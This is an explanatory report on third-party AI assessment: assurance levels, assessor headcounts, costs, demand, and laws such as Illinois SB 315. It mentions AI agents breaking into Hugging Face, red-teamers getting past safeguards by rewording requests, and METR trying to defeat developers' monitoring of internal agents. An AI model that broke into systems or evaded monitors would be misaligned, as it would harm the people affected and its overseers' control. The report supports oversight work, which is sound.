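# Building a healthy ecosystem of third-party AI assessors: capacity, demand and assessment methods

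## What third-party AI assessors do

Third-party AI assessors are organisations outside an AI developer that test its models, check its safety claims or examine its practices. This work, collectively called assessment, ranges from a few days of trying to make a chatbot misbehave to months inside a developer's offices. The practice is young, and OpenAI dates its own work with outside testers from the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. Few people beyond specialists took an interest until 2026. In July of that year, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, the heads of several leading developers were calling for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed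 this call and tried to make it more specific. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four third-party assessors.

Developers test their own models and know them far better than outside assessors do, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to bring in outsiders as well. The company that decides how hard to look for a danger also stands to lose if it finds one, since a serious finding can hold up a release. Teams that have built something together tend to stop voicing doubts about it. A developer can't solve these problems by publishing everything, because some details are trade secrets and details of its safeguards would help people who want to break them. Someone outside the company therefore has to examine the confidential material and report on it.

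Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, though its reasoning can be judged on its merits. There is also some direct evidence that outside assessors find problems worth fixing. In tests before release, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems that developers then fixed. It is harder to say how much outside assessors miss.

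### One model, from training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time. Suppose a developer starts training one in late 2026. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The model first trains on huge amounts of text, then goes through further rounds that shape its behaviour. Many of these later rounds use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

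Outsiders have seldom seen much of this stage, and the OpenAI agreements are an attempt to change that. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse models during training runs, while the non-profit METR looks at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They list four claims to test, the first of which is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

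The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes two stages of testing for a near-final model. In the first, testers look for dangerous capabilities. Another report from the Frontier Model Forum lists the usual ones: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automated hacking, and AI research that the model does on its own. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and in the second stage testers check whether they work. Outside testers can take part in both stages. In the second, they mostly try to get past the safeguards, for example by rewording a forbidden request or by pressing the model over a long conversation until it stops refusing. This is called red-teaming, and Sherwood News names Haize Labs as one commercial firm that did it for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

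Assessors also review developers' safety arguments and company practices. A developer may write a report arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an outsider may review the argument, as METR did with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. An auditor may examine who at the company had the authority to stop the release, whether staff followed the company's published procedure, and how well the company protects the model's weights from theft. A certification firm may check the company's management system, meaning the policies, roles and records it uses to run its AI work, against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate applies to the organisation rather than to the particular model.

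Assessors' work continues after a model is released. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Few models are examined by all these assessors, though. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, participation was voluntary and involved only a few developers.

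Fine-tuning turns an existing model, called the base model, into a new one by training it further on new data, which changes its weights. Developers keep the weights of closed models private and give customers access through controlled interfaces. They publish the weights of open-weight models, which anyone may then download, run, inspect or fine-tune, as RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, explains. RUSI also distinguishes a model from the system built around it, which has its own filters, data and users. One base model can therefore underlie many products that no assessor has examined.

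### What each word lets a reader conclude

In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) found that people use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and says this ambiguity creates false expectations about assessors' work. It helps to distinguish the terms by what a reader may conclude from each.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. A model that produces a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that this version did not, with these prompts and this amount of effort. In an early post, UK AISI described independent evaluations as a snapshot and judged the science too immature for them to certify a system as safe.

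An audit is a structured check of claims, systems or practices against a stated standard, and it ends in a reported conclusion. A clean audit means that the company met the standard, as far as the auditor could see, but the standard itself may be too weak. For example, New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* judges the law's scope too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

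AI assurance is the wider market in services and tools that measure and communicate whether an AI system deserves trust. It includes work that a company does on itself, so the term does not imply independence. Certification is a formal statement that a person, process or product meets a standard. Accreditation is a finding by an authorised body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, that an organisation is competent to assess or certify others. A certificate from an accredited firm is good evidence that the firm was competent to do the checking, but the reader still has to look up what it checked.

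In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) use "third-party" more strictly, only for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review. They call a hired auditor "second-party", though they admit that the line blurs in practice. Their definition would exclude much of the work on unreleased models, because developers typically grant access by private contract. The looser definition, any assessor independent of both developer and customer, fits the field better, but when an assessor has a contract with the developer, it still matters who wrote the terms.

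### New facts and supplied facts

The Frontier Model Forum sorts assessors' work into three functions by its use to the developer. In confirmation, the assessor checks work the developer has already done. This may include re-running the developer's tests, examining whether a test measures what it is meant to (for example, whether a biology quiz detects the ability to make a weapon or only textbook knowledge), or tracing the argument from the results to the decision to release. In robustness work, assessors use their own methods, including attacks, to test whether the developer's conclusion holds. In supplementation, they provide expertise or extra staff for the developer's internal testing.

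Supplementation is useful, but it isn't really a check on the developer. A developer can truthfully announce that outside experts worked on its model even if they only helped its own team. Goodfire's role at OpenAI seems to be at least partly supplementation. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood who posts on LessWrong, instead distinguishes "fact generation" from "evidence analysis". A team that measures whether a model can hack a server generates a fact. METR's review of the Anthropic report was evidence analysis, because METR judged material that Anthropic had supplied. These categories don't match the Forum's, since re-running a developer's test counts as confirmation but still produces new facts. Buck thinks the two jobs need different skills, doubts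 that one organisation should do both, and criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for conflating them.

The distinction matters mainly because the two kinds of work can go wrong in different ways. Assessors who generate facts may test badly or test the wrong thing, while those who analyse evidence may reason perfectly but from a selection that the developer made. Using public documents avoids the problem of secrecy but has its own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the published safety frameworks of twelve developers and found that a company adopting every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. This result is informative about the documents but can't show whether the companies follow them.

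### Who does the work, and for whom

Non-profit evaluators such as METR mostly develop their own tests and study the most capable models. They usually deal directly with a developer, even when donors pay for the work, because the developer controls access to the models. Commercial testers sell their services, often to developers who want to find weaknesses before attackers do. Sherwood News notes that red-teamers usually sign nondisclosure agreements covering some of what they find. Accounting and certification firms come from older trades and are used to checking records and procedures. Their natural clients are companies that must satisfy a customer, an insurer or a regulator.

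Government institutes work for the state. They can assess classified subjects, where a developer may lack both the data and the expertise. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the assessments, and want private auditors under public supervision, roughly as in financial auditing. Academics often have no client. They are free to publish, but the trade-off is limited access, since most outside evaluators see only what an ordinary user sees.

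### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different degrees of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show this difference. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system through its interface, in several versions, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000–600,000 |
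| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems and some of their internals; samples of training logs; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, including weights; all relevant staff and decisions; continuous records of computing use | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
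| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but a company that tried to hide a training run would probably succeed. At AAL-3, auditors should detect most concealment. The goal of AAL-4 is modeled on arms control, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

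Higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor may correctly conclude that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only staff use. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and it is why an AAL-1 finding about one system is limited evidence about the company as a whole.

In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice, with METR's sabotage review among the first examples. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, feasible by about mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. Apollo's engagement at OpenAI looks like AAL-2 in its length and in some of the material it covers, but it falls short in breadth. It concerns one family of risks, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can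 withhold information on security or intellectual-property grounds and chooses which staff Apollo may interview.

### What a healthy ecosystem needs

The assessors, their clients, their funders and the rules they work under make up an ecosystem. It is healthy when it has enough competent assessors, steady demand for their work, real access, independence, and methods that keep up with the models. Having one of these doesn't make up well for lacking another. A hundred skilled assessors will not uncover much if they see only what a developer selects for them, and a team of three can do little with complete access.

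The Frontier Model Forum's report acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous and secure work on frontier models. Demand for assessments is unreliable where it depends on companies' goodwill. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes an expert who says that because companies grant access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". The expert also attributes short testing windows and limited access to this voluntary arrangement.

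Assessors need access to the evidence that would change their conclusions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The AI Evaluator Forum letter gives a usable minimum for independence: developers should not own or govern the assessor or have other significant business with it, no payment should depend on the findings, and the assessor should keep full editorial control.

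The last condition may be the hardest to meet because AI systems keep changing. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that they are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and Axios describes models outgrowing the standard cyber tests. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

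## Counting the assessors and the work they can do

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British AI assurance market at more than 524 companies, about 12,500 workers and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised bodies assessing frontier AI for safety employ only a few hundred people full-time worldwide. Both estimates may well be right, since they count different things. Someone planning for frontier assessments needs the smaller number, and also needs to know how much work those people can do in a year.

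### What the British figures count

The 524 companies supply AI assurance goods or services in the UK, so the count includes companies that sell software as well as those that examine AI systems. Only 84 specialise in AI assurance, according to *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), an article from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' professional body. The other 440 or so presumably have other lines of business too.

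The roadmap also includes an estimate of 161 "UK-based" assurance firms, but the government does not explain how this fits with the 524. Perhaps most of the 524 have their headquarters abroad and sell into Britain. If so, 161 is the better guide to domestic supply, but relying on it without seeing the definitions would still be a mistake.

The 12,500 workers average about 24 per company, but that total does not separate people who test AI systems from people who sell software, write policies or run the office. The £1 billion is gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy from others. ICAEW calls it "revenues", but revenue is what customers pay and is normally larger. Neither gross value added nor revenue measures spending on independent assessment. Forecasts for the market also differ widely. ICAEW cites an official forecast of more than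 £6.53 billion by 2035, while the government's roadmap, published six months later, forecasts £18.8 billion for the same year if the country overcomes barriers to adopting AI.

The government describes third-party firms as a "relatively small portion" of this market but gives no number. It also admits that the quality of what the market sells is unclear. Some organisations certify competence in AI assurance, but the United Kingdom Accreditation Service has accredited none of them. Tim Gordon, a consultant whom ICAEW interviewed, thought there were probably more assurers "trying to work out what they should be doing" than doing it.

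A more useful count would start with the list of companies and remove those that only check their own products, then those that sell tools or advice but never report a conclusion about someone else's system. An official could then ask which of the remaining firms have tested a general-purpose model, and which could hold an unreleased one securely. No published British figure in the roadmap or the ICAEW article goes beyond the first step, but probably very few firms would remain after the last.

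The same care is needed with the EU's notified bodies, which member states designate under the AI Act to check certain high-risk systems. The Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of these bodies and the activities each may carry out. The activities matter more than the total, because a body competent to examine a medical device containing AI may be unable to test a frontier model.

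### The frontier end

METR is the best documented of the private assessors. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and 30 people in April 2026, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express. Business Insider counted 35 that summer, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. In October, CNBC (2026) reported fewer than 50 full-time staff. In late November, METR's website listed leadership and policy staff, seven people in operations, and 25 technical staff, who are the best measure of how many people can run a test.

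METR's funding has grown much faster than its staff. CNBC reported commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, and METR's *Updates* page confirms the $71 million. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, while the 2024 figure comes from a tax filing for a single year. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from one philanthropic initiative in October 2024. This is more than all the contributions in that year's filing, so METR must have recorded at least some of the grant in another year.

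Even so, METR is no longer short of money. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) still asked for funds. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that by the following summer METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was saying it could raise what it needed but could not find enough researchers. At the time, METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

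Other private assessors are smaller or do different work. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research at 15 to 20 people in January 2026. If it has not grown much since, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are about a third of its staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, and it announced a $40 million funding round in August. It builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the work of particular industries, so its growth adds less to the capacity for testing dangerous capabilities than one might expect from its headcount. Accenture has a huge workforce, but the employees who will test safeguards inside Anthropic are from Faculty, its specialist AI business.

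A count of organisations is even less informative. The AI Evaluator Forum started in December 2025 with eight members: Transluce, METR, RAND, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI, where Brundage works), SecureBio, Princeton HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. RAND is a large research institute that mostly studies other subjects, while Princeton HAL is a university group. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom.

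Government institutes employ a large share of the world's specialists. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, while the American CAISI has "substantially fewer resources". If "a few hundred" specialists means about 300, the UK institute employs around a third of them, and a single UK budget decision could change the count more than the growth of several non-profits. On the same assumption, the British assurance workforce would be about forty times as large as the worldwide group of specialists.

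### What one assessment takes

Headcounts are only useful if we know how many hours an assessment takes. Few assessors publish this, but four recent cases give the number of people and the length of the work. We calculated the hours below from those figures, assuming full-time work of 40 hours a week, or eight hours a day for the Hugging Face case. They exclude preparation and any work done elsewhere.

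| Case in 2026 | People and time | Approximate expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR tries to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents | 1 person, 3 weeks | 120 |
| METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI | 3 people, 6 days | 140 |
| METR and Redwood try to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents | 2 people, 3 weeks | 240 |
| Apollo examines OpenAI's alignment claims | 6 people, 4 months | 4,200 |

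The largest is about 35 times the smallest, and none of them covers a whole company. The three short ones also drew on years of earlier work by people who already knew what to look for. This is one reason why dividing the number of assessors by the hours per case gives a misleading measure of capacity.

Assessors also do much more than assess. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on what public models can do, had eleven contributors, eight of whom are among the 25 technical staff listed on METR's website. Someone has to build new tests, maintain the software and check suspicious results as well.

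We can instead count the assessments an organisation finishes. METR published at least ten between January and late November 2026: the eight on its updates page, the Hugging Face investigation and a report on four companies. Six concerned Anthropic alone and three OpenAI alone. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the remaining one, which also covered Google and Meta. It was a far bigger job than the others, because METR obtained access to the companies' most capable internal models, used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, and collected private information about how each company used its agents. Ten assessments a year from one of the leading organisations is not many, and nearly all of them were about just two developers.

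Computing costs vary even more than hours. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment with 16,564 calls to eight models that cost $5.35 in total. Costs can be that low when the questions and answers are short. Tests of agents can cost far more, because the model may work for hours and every step adds to the bill. On *BixBench3* (2026), a set of 20 research tasks in computational biology, the average attempt took 6.8 hours and used 102 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The average cost per task ran from $0.35 for the cheapest model to $129 for the most expensive. One pass through all 20 tasks therefore costs from $7 to about $2,600, and a careful tester would want several passes.

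Research tasks can cost even more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR allowed up to $10,000 a run when it asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model. One run for each model could therefore cost $60,000.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking is rising because newer models are larger and reason at greater length before they answer, even though AI companies keep cutting the price of a given level of performance. For some models, a single run of a well-known programming benchmark costs thousands of dollars. In April 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that one agent benchmark cost $1,265 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $9 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, so small academic groups can much more easily afford to test the second model.

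Building a test may cost more than running it. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors, lists $200,000 for a six-month task force on whether models manipulate people, and $500,000 for similar tests that the non-profit FAR.AI is developing for the EU AI Office. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an entire AAL-1 audit would cost at least $300,000.

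Calendar time is harder to get. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of models' judgement in running experiments, the median run took 48 hours, and the researchers ran each model six times. Assessors can start all six runs at once if the developer allows enough traffic. But if they then find a mistake in their setup, they have lost two days, and a five-day window leaves time for only one more attempt.

Published budgets also leave out some of the cost. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses significant free tokens from them, so its computing bill would be higher at the usual price. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators report the tokens, dollars and time a test needed, what their cost figures leave out, and how far the work departed from the plan. A funder could reasonably make this a condition of a grant. Evaluators should also report expert hours, because without them nobody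 can tell whether an assessor is working faster or just doing less work.

### What assessors were doing at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues' review of practice, which describes the field as of December 2025, is the best available baseline. They used published sources where they could and otherwise relied on their own experience, so the review isn't a statistical survey.

They found that assessments covered a narrow range. Assessors with private access mostly tested what a model could do with biology, chemistry, nuclear material or hacking, and increasingly whether it deceived people. They rarely examined whether a company would notice a user who split a harmful job into innocent-looking parts across several accounts. The authors knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, and no third-party testing of a Chinese model before release.

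Limited access to models also restricted what assessors could do. They rarely if ever saw a model's training data, its internal workings or its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Most had the same access as an ordinary user, and even that often went wrong. Some connection faults showed up only after hours of testing, and developers sometimes updated a model halfway through, which made the earlier results useless. An assessor who has only a few days can't lose much time to such problems.

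The work was also almost entirely one-off. Companies often changed their systems afterwards without letting outsiders reassess them, and nobody knew how long a finding remained valid.

Some of this has improved. For its June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about the company. OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's post about the assessment. The four-company report and the tests inside Anthropic and OpenAI also go beyond anything in the January review, but they are too few to show that ordinary practice has changed.

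### How a shortage shows itself

Well-paid vacancies combined with unmet requests are the clearest evidence of a shortage, and METR has both. Governments, companies and even religious groups had asked it for help, and Barnes told Business Insider that there was far more work than METR could cover. Its progress report to donors is more positive, with "strong interest from candidates" and several excellent hires. Both accounts may be accurate if many people apply but few already have the skills. An official who wants to measure unmet demand should ask each assessor how many requests it turned down in the past year and how long the accepted ones waited.

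Short test windows are a more ambiguous sign of a shortage of assessors. Testers told Axios in July that they sometimes had days where they used to have weeks, and that several of them often shared one connection with a strict cap on its use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations (2026)* likewise finds that windows are often much shorter than the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests. But developers set these windows and are in a hurry to release, so hiring more assessors would not lengthen them. If a regulator mistakes this shortage of access for a shortage of people, it will spend money on training that changes little.

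Demand is also rising faster than assessors can hire. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six technology companies signed a White House document in September that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. If each company kept a team the size of Apollo's at OpenAI all year, they would need 36 full-time specialists, more than METR's entire technical staff, to cover one family of risks. Brundage and colleagues are fairly optimistic that the field could reach broad coverage at the lower assurance levels by drawing on people from related professions, but they do not think it could immediately meet demand for the highest levels from every developer.

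The most serious sign of a shortage would be assessments that never happen because nobody is free to do them. This could happen under the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to obtain independent external evaluations but, as Brundage and colleagues note, only if they can find qualified assessors. A developer that searched hard and found nobody looks the same on paper as one that barely searched. To tell them apart, the EU AI Office could ask any signatory that relies on this exception whom it approached, when, what access and time it offered, and why each assessor declined.

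## Creating steady demand for independent assessment

Assessors can only hire and train people if they expect to have work next year. So far, much of their work has depended on developers' goodwill. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies, academics and campaign groups. Its paper *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that demand for independent assurance falls well short of its value, and that regulation, liability and market expectations create that demand.

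### Why too few people buy assessments

Most buyers can't tell a good assessment from a bad one. Suppose one firm spends four months trying to break a developer's safeguards, another spends a week, and both report that they found nothing serious. A customer would need to know a lot about AI testing to see the difference. If customers treat the two reports as equal, the developer has no commercial reason to pay for the four months, and careful firms lose business to careless ones. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market. Partnership on AI expects demand to grow as assessors improve, which is probably right but somewhat circular, since assessors need income to improve.

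Most of the benefit of independent assessment goes to people who don't pay for it. If an assessor finds that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the developer fixes it, everyone is a little safer but nobody pays the developer for that. The developer will tend to buy only enough assessment to protect its own business, which may be far less than society would want.

Finally, a bad result hurts the company that paid for the assessment. It can delay a release and give an injured person's lawyer something to quote in court. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid commissioning assessments, or to keep the scope narrow when they do.

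These problems affect the businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* says that such businesses care about risk but face unclear regulatory expectations and an immature market. The service they request least is monitoring after a product is in use, as one would expect if they mainly want a certificate to help make a sale, because later monitoring can only confirm or undermine the certificate. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* also blames limited awareness of risk and fragmented regulation. Resaro sells assurance, so it has an interest in the view that buyers underestimate their risks. Greater awareness might help with hospitals or banks, but it's unlikely to change much at frontier developers, which already know more about the risks than their assessors do.

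### Developers' promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to put controls on its models, have an internal team check them, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and assign a board committee to receive everyone's reports and see that problems are fixed.

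The outside assessor has a narrow task, which is to examine whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An assessor could truthfully report that a filter works as designed even if the design is too weak to stop a determined person. The quoted commitments contain no deadline, frequency or duty to publish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet to set the standards themselves.

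Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to assess or what counts as independence, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but her description matches the accord's wording.

The accord may still do some good, because a board committee that receives an outsider's report can't easily claim later that it didn't know what the report found. But how much new work the accord has created is unclear, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced plans to expand their use of outside evaluators. A better test is whether the other four signatories give assessors work they would not otherwise have had.

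Even when a developer invites an assessor, the assessor has little say over the terms. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio scaled back its plans to fit and then received only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that changing the balance of power would take legal mandates. Even a four-day test counts as an outside evaluation, so the number of completed evaluations is a poor measure of whether developers are keeping their promises.

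### Customers, public buyers and investors

Customers can create demand for assessments without a legal requirement by refusing to buy until they see a report. The best-established example is SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls over matters such as data security, which business customers often request from software suppliers. Desai describes a new offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that combines standards for AI agents with insurance. The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC's own standard and includes technical retesting every quarter. Regular retesting can help build capacity because a firm that knows it will test the same client four times a year can hire someone to do it.

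Customer demand for assessment is fairly steady once most large customers ask for the same report, since a supplier without it loses sales. But customers mostly ask about risks to themselves. A bank will want to know whether an AI agent might leak its account data, but has much less reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. Customers may also accept a certificate without reading what it covers. Desai suggests they ask who did the assessment, whether that firm had the right expertise, which safeguards it examined and what it left out.

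A government can use its purchasing in the same way, and has better reasons than a private buyer to consider harm to others. Partnership on AI thinks pressure from public and private buyers could persuade developers to give assessors more access, though more direct policy may also be necessary. Purchasing rules also have a legal advantage in the United States. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on frontier AI, would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on developers. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists state procurement rules among those the bill would not affect, so states could still refuse to buy from developers that hadn't been audited.

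Purchasing rules are limited because they reach only products the government wants to buy, and because excluding a product is easier than assessing it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models. There may be good security reasons for such a ban, but it would create no work for assessors.

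Investors could also make an assessment a condition of funding. They can demand confidential information that customers never see, and they have more to lose than most customers if a developer fails. But they also lose money if a finding delays a profitable release, and they can't lose more than they invested, however large the harm to everyone else. They will probably insist on good evidence about ordinary business risks and give too little attention to catastrophic ones.

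Some of this market demand depends on the law. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, acknowledges that regulations such as the EU's AI Act have been one incentive for AI assurance so far. The institute argues that relying on market incentives instead of regulation would require organisations to agree on shared definitions and practices.

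### Insurance and protection from lawsuits

Insurance seems like a good solution to the problem of assessment quality. An insurer that has to pay when a company's AI causes a loss has reason to require an assessment before selling a policy, charge more after a bad result, and avoid assessors who miss problems. Unlike an assessor's ordinary customers, the insurer loses its own money if the assessment was careless.

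Partnership on AI expects insurance to increase demand eventually but warns that it is "not a ready-made lever". Insurers need reliable assessments before they can price the risk, so the assurance market has to develop further first. Insurance also mainly covers legal liability, and people harmed by a frontier model might never be able to prove in court which model was responsible. In the worst cases, the losses might exceed the limit of any policy. Insurers that can't price AI losses can also exclude them from their policies, which requires no assessor. For the next few years, insurance is more likely to create demand for assessments of customer-service agents and hiring tools than of the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

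Lawmakers could instead reward assessment with some protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have given developers with an approved certificate a defence against certain injury claims. Such protection could strongly encourage developers to seek assessment if they expect to be sued, but it would have little effect if courts seldom hold developers liable.

Protection from lawsuits may leave an injured person without compensation if the assessor makes a mistake. Developers would also look for whichever approved assessor was easiest to satisfy, so the state would have to supervise assessors closely. Legal protection would also partly weaken the insurance incentive, since a company with less liability needs less insurance. A narrower version would let a court treat a rigorous assessment as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, without making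 it a complete defence.

### What the law requires

Legal duties can apply to companies that would never volunteer for assessment, but they differ in which companies they cover and whether they require an outside assessor.

| Rule | Who must be assessed | By whom | How often | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | An independent third party with technical expertise in frontier-model safety | Every year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later |
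| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, for models that pose "systemic risk" | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | As part of each full risk assessment, including before a model goes on the market | AI Act duties began in August 2025; enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| EU high-risk rules | Providers of AI for listed sensitive uses or in regulated products | Often the provider itself; a notified body in some cases | Before sale and after substantial changes | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
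| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Large frontier developers, with an extra duty for the very largest | An independent auditor, plus a licensed verification organisation for the very largest | Every year; continuously for the very largest | Not law |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion | An independent auditor | Within the year before use | Enforced since July 2023 |

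Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its legislature passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by 110 votes to 0 in one chamber and 52 to 5 in the other, with the backing of AI companies, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. When NPR reported in the autumn that no law mandated outside evaluation, it overlooked this one, though it was right that no developer in Illinois yet had to do anything.

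According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and examines its internal controls for doing so. The auditor's report must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act also requires screening for conflicts of interest.

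The main weakness is that the auditor works largely from the developer's own rules. The Act requires each large developer to write and follow a framework that includes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An auditor may therefore find that a company with a lax framework complied with it fully. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well developed for company accounts but barely exist for frontier AI.

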